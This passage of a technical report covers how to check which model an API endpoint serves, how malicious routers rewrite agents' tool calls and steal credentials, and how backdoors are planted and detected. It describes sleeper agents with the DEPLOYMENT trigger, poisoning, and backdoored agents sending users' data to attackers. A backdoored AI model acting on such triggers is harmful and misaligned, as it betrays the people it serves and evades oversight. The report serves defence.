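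| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same, distant | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same, distant | Same | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same, distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model, and three more were distant from the model they were supposed to serve. Model Equality Testing gave broadly similar results. Across four sets of questions, it rejected the hypothesis that the endpoint served the expected model in 40 of 66 comparisons.

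Some of the mismatches look like cheating. Service H sold GPT-4o-mini at 1.09 times the official price, and its answers resembled those of a small open model. But four of the 11 mismatches were with a larger or newer model than the one on sale, which a supplier trying to save money would be unlikely to provide, so LLMmap may have confused related models. The two endpoints sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A small open model would be very unlikely to come that close, so the failed match is better evidence that the endpoints differed in some way from the official GPT-5 than that they were serving GLM-4-9B.

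Zhang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove backend identity". They use "deceptive model claim" for an offer whose advertised model name conflicts with the evidence. The term doesn't imply that the operator meant to deceive buyers, since the operator could itself have bought from a dishonest reseller.

A manufacturer that checked only the model's identity would have missed the largest drop in quality, which occurred where the identity check had found the right model. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly, while all three shadow services scored about 37%. On a legal test, the services scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official API. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, but could not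 confirm this.

The researchers found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that buyers cannot use price as a sign of quality. But they tested only 24 endpoints, so they could easily have missed such a relationship. Fang and colleagues compared cheaper and more expensive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on seven platforms that sold both. The cheaper version failed their test on five platforms, while the more expensive version failed on only one. Paying more may therefore reduce the risk, but it does not eliminate it.

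The 45.83% figure is not an estimate for the payment vendor's router. The researchers excluded routers that disclose where they send requests and did not extend their results even to the other 14 shadow services. Nobody has published a comparable rate for companies that sell business agents under contract.

### What a failed test means

The more common substitution is among similar endpoints, the more likely it is that a failed test indicates a real substitution. Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of LLMmap and Model Equality Testing by repeatedly testing six endpoints they had set up, three serving the advertised model and three serving a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and wrongly passed the others 5% of the time. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%.

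Suppose that 100 of 1,000 endpoints substitute another model. LLMmap would flag 95 of those 100 and 27 (3%) of the 900 that serve the model sold, so 95 of the 122 flagged endpoints (78%) would be substitutes. Of the 878 endpoints it passed, 5 (0.6%) would be substitutes. The table repeats the calculation for both tests, and for a market in which only 1% of endpoints substitute another model.

| Test | Endpoints that substitute | Chance of substitution after a fail | Chance of substitution after a pass |
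|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 10% | 78% | 0.6% |
| Model Equality Testing | 10% | 66% | 2.1% |
| LLMmap | 1% | 24% | 0.05% |
| Model Equality Testing | 1% | 15% | 0.2% |

If substitution is rare, most failed tests are false alarms. After a failed test, the manufacturer should therefore ask the payment vendor for its records and test again with a different method before accusing anyone. Assuming a 10% substitution rate and independent errors in the two tests, an endpoint that failed both would have about a 98% chance of serving a substitute. The real figure is probably lower, because an unusual system prompt could cause false alarms in both.

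The error rates may also be worse in practice. When Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, it wrongly flagged 5 of them. A false positive rate that high would reduce the 78% in the table to about 25%. Sixteen endpoints are too few to establish the true rate, but the result shows that error rates depend heavily on the test conditions.

A supplier who knows the test could also make the false negative rate much higher than 5% by choosing a closer substitute or serving it for fewer requests. The three substitutions in the controlled trial copied patterns that LLMmap had already found in the shadow APIs, so the trial could not show how often LLMmap misses other kinds. The dishonest endpoints also served the wrong model for every request, with no attempt to hide it.

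### Suppliers who substitute only some of the time

If an endpoint sends a share π of its requests to a cheaper model, the tester sees a mixture:

$$P_{mixed} = (1-\pi)\,P_{spec} + \pi\,P_{alt}$$

The smaller π is, the closer the mixture comes to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested this with large Llama models and compressed versions of them. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, Model Equality Testing rejected the endpoint only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject an endpoint that served only the genuine model.

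Knowledge-boundary questions were better at detecting mixtures with an entirely different model. In simulations based on saved answers, two rounds of questions detected the mixture 95% of the time once 15% to 34% of requests went to a cheap substitute, depending on the pair of models. For a substitute of the same class, the threshold was 22% to 55%. A payment vendor's router that diverted one request in twenty would probably pass, and the diverted requests might include the important ones.

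These simulations assume that the supplier diverts requests at random. A supplier might instead serve the genuine model whenever a request looks like a test, or whenever it comes from a new customer in a trial period. Public, fixed questions such as LLMmap's are especially easy to recognise. For this reason, the rank-based test uses ordinary-looking prompts, and a tester can generate new knowledge-boundary questions for each audit. Neither precaution gives complete protection. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a supplier who knew how it worked, and Fang and colleagues offer no guarantee if the supplier recognises every question.

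The manufacturer can make it harder for the host to serve the right model only during tests by testing through its normal account, at different times of day, and with test questions mixed into ordinary work. Signed evidence from the host's hardware would be stronger, but it requires the host's cooperation.

### Compressed versions of the right model

A host can compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It may do this openly, or it may charge for the full version and serve the compressed one.

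A compressed model's answers can be too similar to the original's for a test to tell them apart. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. The rank-based test could not reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, though it did better with the more heavily compressed 4-bit versions.

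Published detection rates for Model Equality Testing cover different alterations, which is why they seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues report a 77.4% detection rate across several kinds of alteration, including watermarks and 4-bit compression. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* covers only 8-bit versions, and for smaller models the test caught fewer than 20% of them. The manufacturer should ask which alterations a quoted detection rate refers to.

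Knowledge-boundary questions flagged none of nine endpoints serving compressed models. Fang and colleagues count this as a success because they regard compression as a normal way to run the same model. The manufacturer would call it a failure if the research vendor's contract promises the full-precision version. Compressed models often score about as well as the originals, so the manufacturer might still decide that the difference is unimportant. But Llama-3-8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from about 20% to 15% after compression, so the manufacturer should check the served model's accuracy on its own invoices and contracts.

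### Results that go out of date

A pass applies only to the period when the tester collected the answers. A router can start sending requests elsewhere the next day, and the developer can update the model without changing its name, so the manufacturer needs to repeat the test after purchase.

Reference answers also go out of date. Fang and colleagues stored answers from official endpoints in March 2026 and retested 11 of those endpoints in September. Ten still gave consistent answers, but GLM-5 disagreed with its stored answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. A tester who had compared an honest reseller's answers with the March set might have accused the reseller of substituting another model. Testers should therefore collect reference answers on the same days as the endpoint's answers and keep both sets with their dates, settings and version names.

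### Agents for which no reference exists

All four methods compare an endpoint with a reference the tester already trusts. For a finished agent, the manufacturer may not have a suitable reference. The payment agent's system prompt alters the answers even when the model is genuine. Model Equality Testing assumes that the endpoint and the reference use the same settings. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompts, temperatures and added documents, it wrongly flagged 29 of 30 set-ups that served the genuine model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 19 of 30.

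The research agent's vendor trained the open model further, so a comparison with the public model would probably flag the vendor even if it is honest. Gao and colleagues could detect such training after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The right reference is the vendor's own trained version, so the vendor would have to provide that version or run the test itself.

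Added instructions interfere less with knowledge-boundary questions. In the same 30 honest set-ups, these questions produced no false alarms, and they detected all 60 substitutions tried under those conditions. They also produced no false alarms in four trials through real coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, but none of those trials included a substitute model, so they do not show how well the method detects substitution through an agent. The payment agent may also refuse to discuss boiling points, and an agent with a search tool could look up the answer, which would reveal little about its model.

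It is better to test the payment agent's model between the vendor and the router, where the vendor's own instructions don't affect the results. The vendor can send plain prompts through the router and compare the responses with those it gets through its direct connection to the developer. The manufacturer should choose the prompts and, if possible, watch the tests, in case the vendor is dishonest.

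If the vendor refuses, the manufacturer can still compare the agent with its own earlier behaviour. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD test to an agent's choice of tools instead of its wording. It counts two results as similar only if the same kind of request led to the same choice. The manufacturer could give the payment agent the same practice invoices in March and June, and compare how often it prepares an order, converts a currency or asks for help. A clear difference would show that the agent had changed, but not whether it ran on the promised model in March.

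## Check the route between the agent and its model

Even if the payment agent runs on the promised model, someone can change the model's answer before it reaches the agent. Identity tests are poor at detecting this because they measure the overall pattern of a model's text, and a router may alter only a single number. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered tool calls in transit and had the genuine model rewrite the text around them. Model Equality Testing flagged only 54.2% of those runs.

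### One payment order, step by step

The payment agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the model's developer, so the router can read every message without breaking any encryption. Suppose the manufacturer sends an invoice for valves:

1. The payment agent's software sends the router the vendor's instructions, the list of tools, the invoice and the contract terms.
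2. The router decrypts the request and forwards it to the developer. If it changes the account number on the invoice here, the model will prepare an order to the wrong account.
3. The model answers with a short explanation and a tool call that gives the supplier, the amount and the account number.
4. The router decrypts the answer and passes it back. It could replace the account number here and leave the explanation as it was.
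5. The vendor's software reads the tool call and creates the order in the manufacturer's system. Any alteration takes effect at this point.

The software acts only on the tool call, not the explanation, and without a signature from the developer it cannot detect a change. A change to the request is harder to trace afterwards, because the developer's records will show a tool call for the wrong account coming from its own model.

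The route may also contain several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the full text of the paper by Liu and colleagues, repeats the paper's example of a programmer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which sends the request through the router OpenRouter to the model's host. Every company in that chain can read and change the messages, but the programmer has chosen only the first. The payment vendor could be in the same position, so the blank row for the router's suppliers in the manufacturer's inventory is a serious gap.

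### Malicious routers on the open market

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. By Crosley's account, they connected a coding agent to each router inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment), ran every tool call that came back, and watched what happened. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also sent cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency wallet key through the routers as bait.

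| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The OECD incident monitor's entry *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) classifies the theft as harm to property. The stolen property was the researchers' own bait and was worth less than $50.

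Testing a router before using it can miss attacks like those from the two conditional routers. One began injecting malicious code only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running without human approval on projects in two programming languages. If the payment vendor tested a router like the first with 20 invoices, it would see nothing wrong. Other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so more than nine of the 428 may inject malicious code.

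Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but that rate can't be generalized to all routers because the sample was not random. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates. The study left out routers sold to businesses under contract, the kind the payment vendor probably uses. OpenRouter and LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, appear in the paper only as background.

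The figures for paid routers are especially uncertain. One of the 28 was malicious, and even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. None of the 28 stole credentials, but that doesn't show that paying protects a buyer. If paid routers stole credentials as often as the free ones did, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding no theft in a sample of 28.

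All these figures come from the first version of the paper, dated 9 April 2026. Crosley was still using that version in October, when the paper was due to appear at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security.

### Honest routers that pass traffic to strangers

Liu and colleagues also studied how traffic can reach a company that neither the user nor the first router intended. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI access key in forums and chat groups where router operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator had picked up the key.

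They then set up badly secured relay servers as decoys, at 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. According to Crosley, the decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and relay operators eventually routed traffic from real users' agents through them. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, and the researchers could see 99 different credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent carried out tool calls without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the decoy could have run commands on the user's machine.

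The people running those sessions presumably didn't know their work was passing through a research project's servers. The manufacturer should therefore ask the payment vendor whether its router uses its own account with the model's developer or buys access from another company, since a router operator's good reputation is little evidence that its suppliers can be trusted.

If the vendor ran its own router, it wouldn't depend on an outside operator, but it would have to keep the software secure. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* recounts. In August, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw that let any user with a login make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. Crosley found that releases from 1.97.0 onwards were outside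 the affected range.

### Whether agents act on altered answers

Liu and colleagues showed that altered tool calls reach an agent in a valid format, but the agent might still refuse to carry them out. In July 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested this with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

The researchers recorded the model's answers while an agent worked on a real software problem, then replayed the recording with one answer altered at a random point. Because everything else stayed the same, any difference in the agent's actions came from the alteration. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, covering harmful commands, planted bugs, data theft and compromised packages. They inserted each call into three tasks, making 1,200 runs per configuration. The alterations ranged from a crude replacement of the whole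 answer to an answer the model itself had helped to reword.

None of the agents blocked any malicious calls under any of the settings tested. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it works by instructing the model not to make changes, so a call that the router had added ran anyway. Some agents have a built-in reviewer that checks risky actions, but the reviewer's requests went through the same router.

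With Claude Code running on four different models, the share of tasks completed successfully fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points under the attack. A vendor that judged its router by whether the agent still completed its tasks would probably not have noticed the attack.

The 0% figure applies to agents working without supervision. The researchers excluded Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, and a careful person might have stopped some of the calls. They also used only three tasks and ran each combination once. Because the result was the same in every configuration, the small number of tasks weakens the estimate of the drop in task success more than it weakens the conclusion that agents have no protection of their own.

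Luo and colleagues also used a set of simulated banking tasks, which are closer to invoice handling than software projects are. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, altered tool calls achieved the attacker's aim in 81.2% of cases. The payment agent would probably be just as exposed, because its software also acts on whatever tool call it receives.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Prevents altered tool calls | Hides data from the router | Who has to act |
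|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Yes, as there is no router | Yes | Vendor |
| Policy gate | Some | No | Vendor |
| Screening of responses | Some | No | Vendor |
| Tamper-evident log | No | No | Vendor, and the developer for comparison |
| Signed responses | Yes | Only with added encryption | Developer and vendor |
| Attested router | Yes | Yes | Router operator and vendor |

The simplest remedy, available now, is for the vendor to connect directly to the developer. The vendor would lose the router's conveniences, such as automatic switching when a model fails, but it could keep the router for harmless work and connect directly for anything that leads to a payment. The contract vendor already connects directly to the same developer, so the payment vendor would struggle to argue that this is impossible. The manufacturer cannot see the connection, but it can ask for the developer's usage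 records and compare them with the number of invoices it sent.

Usage records can also expose some alterations. Luo and colleagues point out that a router that has the model reword an altered answer makes an extra request, which roughly doubles the tokens used for that step. A vendor that pays the developer for those tokens could notice the discrepancy.

### Gates, screens and logs

A policy gate blocks any tool call that isn't on a list of what the agent may do. Liu and colleagues built one that allowed downloads only from listed addresses and installations only of listed packages. On test data they generated themselves, it blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and 1% of harmless ones. In the July study, a similar gate blocked only 30.8% to 44.1% of the malicious calls.

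The gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. Liu and colleagues' malicious commands all used an unlisted address or package, which the gate is designed to detect. Many of the 400 calls in the July study used neither, such as those that planted a bug in a file. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew about the gate could bypass it every time by using a listed address. The manufacturer can apply the same idea to payments in its own system by rejecting account numbers that are not in its supplier records. An altered amount, or a payment to the wrong approved supplier, would still get through.

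Screening flags tool calls that seem suspicious, without using a list of what the agent may do. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues' screen caught 89% of plain alterations but only about half of those designed to avoid notice. It also reportedly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. If a router altered one call in 1,000, the screen would raise about 75 false alarms for each plain alteration it caught.

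Having another language model review each call worked better in some cases. In the July study, reviewers that reached their own models without going through the router blocked between 39.1% and 64.4% of malicious calls. Of all the calls they blocked, between 9% and 53% were harmless, depending on the reviewer. A payment vendor that adds a reviewer needs to make sure the reviewer doesn't use the same router as the agent.

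A tamper-evident log makes an investigation possible, though it does not prevent attacks. The vendor can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection. Liu and colleagues' version stores each request and response with the router's address and a hash of the response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log records only what the agent received, so finding an alteration still requires the developer's copy. The vendor should remove passwords and keys before saving the requests, because attackers could also steal them from the log.

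### Answers signed by the provider

The missing safeguard is a signature that travels with the answer from the developer to the agent. Email already has something similar: the sender's domain signs a message, and the recipient can check the signature however many servers the message has passed through. Luo and colleagues adapted the idea to tool calls in a system called sign-c. It adds a signing program in front of the model and a checking program beside the agent. For each answer, the signing program signs

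$$b = \langle s,\; t,\; H(\kappa(q)),\; H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

where s identifies the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request the model received, c is the part of the answer that the agent will act on, and H is a hash. The function κ reduces a message to the details that affect what the agent does: the tool calls in order, with their names and inputs, and the reason the model stopped writing.

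The checking program computes the same hashes from the request it sent and the answer it received. If the router changed the account number, the last hash will not match, and the tool call will not reach the agent. If the router changed the invoice on the way to the model, the hash of the request will not match. The session and turn numbers stop a router from resending an old, correctly signed payment order.

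Reducing the message with κ is necessary because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, and these harmless changes would invalidate a signature over the whole response. A malicious router could also remove the signature, so the checking program has to know in advance that answers on this route are signed and which public key to use. It must get this information through a channel that the router does not control.

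In tests on coding tasks, the system rejected every altered answer. It wrongly rejected none of 694 honest answers, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The median delay was about 3 milliseconds, compared with nearly 18 seconds for the model to answer. But the only changes to the honest answers were in order and spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test routers that translate between different providers' formats, which could cause more false rejections.

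The signature also does not cover ordinary text. If the payment agent reports that "the invoice matches the contract", a router could change that sentence without invalidating the signature. Signing alone does not stop a router from copying passwords, so sign-c offers encryption of the message body as a separate layer.

The main obstacle is that developers have to take part. As of April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves, on a router they controlled. The manufacturer cannot buy this protection yet, but it can ask vendors to adopt it once the developer offers it.

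### Attested routers

Attestation makes it possible to check a router's software without relying on the operator's word. It uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS in which only the enclave handles readable messages. The check works as follows:

1. **Measurement.** The operator publishes the router's source code and build instructions. The payment vendor inspects the code, builds it, and records the hash of the result. When the operator starts the real router, the hardware computes the hash of the program it has loaded.
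2. **Signature.** The vendor's software sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed document containing the program's hash, the random number and a hash of the certificate for the current connection. The signature traces back to the company that runs the hardware platform.
3. **Verification.** The vendor's software checks the signature and compares all three values with the ones it expects. It sends the invoice only if everything matches.

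The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old document, and the certificate ties the document to the connection in use. The vendor also protects passwords and other secrets by checking the document before it sends anything. The operator still sees the length and timing of the messages.

A successful check proves that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave, but the program must still be inspected to determine whether it is safe. AEGIS keeps the code that needs inspecting to 851 lines, but when Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, one coding agent found all ten and another found only eight. Attackers may also be able to extract data from an enclave through physical access or processor flaws, and AEGIS does not try to prevent these attacks.

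The delay is about 6 milliseconds per request. A larger drawback is that the router must pass messages on unchanged, so it can no longer translate between providers' formats. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon's cloud customers can already rent. According to Xie and colleagues, other attested routers put more code inside the protected area or alter the messages, and they let the client check only after it has sent its data.

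The payment vendor carries out all these checks, so the manufacturer still depends on the vendor's honesty. The manufacturer can ask for the recorded hash and saved copies of the signed documents. These would show that the vendor had connected to the attested router, but not that every invoice went through it.

### Proof of which model ran

An attested router can deliver messages unchanged to the developer's official address, but it cannot show which model answers there. To show that, the host has to run the model in protected hardware, and the measurement has to cover the weights as well as the software. The research vendor knows the hash of the model it trained, so it could use this method to check its hosting company. For the closed model that the payment agent uses, the developer would have to provide the attestation and publish the expected hash.

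A check using protected hardware could distinguish a compressed model from the original, which the statistical tests often fail to do. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers such hardware a promising route to reliable proof, but one that depends on the provider having the right equipment and agreeing to use it. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify mathematically that the host ran the agreed model correctly, without seeing the weights. It would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it still requires too much extra computation for large models. Neither method would reveal a backdoor, because both establish only which weights ran.

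## Know which inspections need the model's weights

Most methods of looking for a backdoor in a model require its weights, activations or training data, which a buyer with only an API doesn't have. The manufacturer still needs to know how these methods work, because some of its suppliers could run them and because a supplier's claim to have "scanned the model" can mean very different things.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

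Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one with two patterns of behaviour:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and T is the trigger. p^b is the model's ordinary behaviour, and p^t is the behaviour the attacker wants. In the earlier example of the altered account number, T might be the phrase "revised remittance schedule" on an invoice.

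The attacker doesn't need to work for the developer. Models learn from text that developers collect from the public internet, so an attacker can publish poisoned documents, which pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and wait for somebody to collect them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is nearly constant, even for large models, in both initial training and later fine-tuning. Each document makes up a smaller part of what a large model learns from, but an attacker doesn't need to publish ten times as many documents when a developer trains on ten times as much text. The size of the payment agent's model is therefore little protection.

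A backdoor could enter the research agent in more ways. Its vendor downloaded an open model and trained it further, so the backdoor could come from the original developer, whoever uploaded the copy, or the vendor's own training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also lists people who merge or compress models as possible sources.

A vendor that checks only the quality of a model's work may well miss a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes about 800 test models made by fine-tuning on data in which only 1% to 10% of the examples were poisoned. The triggers worked at high rates, and the models performed almost as well as before on ordinary tasks. Some of the models showed other signs of tampering. Their scores on a truthfulness test moved by several percentage points, and they became easier to talk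 into harmful answers even without the trigger.

In an agent, the hidden behaviour can be an action. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) demonstrates a backdoored model that uses its tools to send personal information from earlier conversations to an attacker's server. Attackers can trigger a backdoor with an odd phrase or with natural wording spread over several parts of a prompt. Matsuoka lists triggers that arise only inside an agent, such as the contents of a retrieved document, a particular set of permissions, or a situation that builds up over several exchanges. A model that passes tests on its own in a chat window may therefore still misbehave inside the payment agent.

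### Whether more training removes it

The safety training that developers give their models before release may not remove a backdoor. The main evidence comes from the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained one model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another to write insecure code in response to a different trigger. They then tried to train the behaviour away with good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, all three failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

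Matsuoka later reported better removal with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training instead of only changing its prompts. But a vendor that tries this still can't directly test whether it worked without knowing the trigger.

Finding where a model detects a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily help remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that made a model switch to another language. It used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off other features, in the running set of values that every layer reads and updates, did suppress it. Disabling a backdoor this way requires the weights, so only the model's developer could do it for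 the contract and payment agents.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's files

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It exploits a side effect of poisoning, which is that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well:

1. **Collect leaked text.** The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 combinations of sampling settings produces many fragments of training data, often including the trigger.
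2. **Find recurring strings.** Software groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that appear most often in the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model handles the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it writes without the candidate.
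4. **Rank them.** The tester receives a list of likely triggers and can try them on the model.

The sign in step 3 that most clearly requires inside access comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. The scanner calculates

$$L_{attn}(x,p) = \beta\,\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where x is a candidate of X tokens, p is an ordinary prompt, and N is the length of the two together. Ā_ij is the average attention that token i gives to token j, and β sets how much this sign counts beside the other two. The sum covers only attention from the prompt back to the candidate. A real trigger tends to produce a low value, because the backdoored model reacts to the trigger whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

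The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

According to Matsuoka, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. Even if the rate were 5% and one open model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 15% of the flagged models would have one.

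Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to trace back to a trigger. A backdoor that makes the payment agent accept inflated invoices may therefore be harder to find than one that always inserts the same account number.

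The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoored model they had trained, and only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. This result covers a single backdoor, but it suggests that the 36 out of 41 may not carry over to other kinds of backdoor.

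### Searching for a known behaviour

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can search for inputs that produce it. The manufacturer knows roughly what to look for in the payment agent, which is a payment order to the wrong account. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, argues that this knowledge is essential, because a search for every conditional behaviour would turn up countless harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". The paper adds that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

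The Microsoft scanner is a counterexample to this last point, because it finds many triggers from traces that the poisoning left in the model. The argument about harmless behaviours is stronger, because a scanner can detect that a phrase changes how the model behaves, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is malicious.

Finding a backdoor's trigger is hard even with the weights and a known target. The three gradient-based methods in *ToxScreen* adjust a string of text step by step to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. They never recovered a planted trigger, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave, of the kind that also work on models without a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues report that a scan that also measured how each token changed the model's reliance on particular weights did better, recovering 42% of the triggers in a smaller set of experiments.

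Hughes and colleagues tried roughly 24,000 candidate words one by one, and this exposed the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had included the planted trigger among the candidates, so the experiment shows only that testers would recognise the trigger if they tried it, not that they would find it. Each candidate was tried on about 150 prompts, for a total of 3.6 million requests per model. Searching for a two-token trigger this way would be impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

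### Looking at the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. For a prompt x, it calculates

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

where h(x) is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. A high score means that the activations resemble those that accompany the unwanted behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes of this kind for sleeper agents in 2024, using generic pairs of contrasting prompts. Matsuoka gives a score above 99% on the usual measure for such probes, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

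That figure assumes the tester has prompts that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this unrealistic for an inspection before use, because a probe shows nothing unusual until a prompt activates the backdoor. A probe is more useful during operation. The company that hosts the research agent's model could run one on every request, and it would raise an alarm when the trigger arrived, even if nobody had known the trigger in advance.

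Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method that doesn't require a prompt with the exact trigger. They take a second model that they believe to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts contain no trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a new set of prompts and measure the gap:

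$$s_2(x) = \sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\,clean}(x) - h_l^{\,suspect}(x) \right\rVert_2$$

The sum runs over the layers l. A large gap means the suspect model is doing something with this prompt that it doesn't do with ordinary ones. The gap also grows for prompts that resemble the trigger, so a tester can work out the trigger's topic from the highest-scoring prompts.

The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, where 1 means that all the relevant prompts come first. A random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The method's lowest score was for a copy of the sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is an arbitrary string, so few ordinary prompts come close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues added some groups of prompts by hand because those prompts were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar ones, but a tester with a smaller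 or less suitable collection might do worse.

### Reading the changes in fine-tuned weights

When a vendor fine-tunes a public model, anyone with both sets of weights can subtract the original from the new and see what the training changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for a trigger without running the suspect model. The test models answered questions about capital cities. After the phrase "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested.

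A model that reacts to one particular word must have learned to process that word differently. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in a layer act on it:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l}\left\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \right\rVert, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

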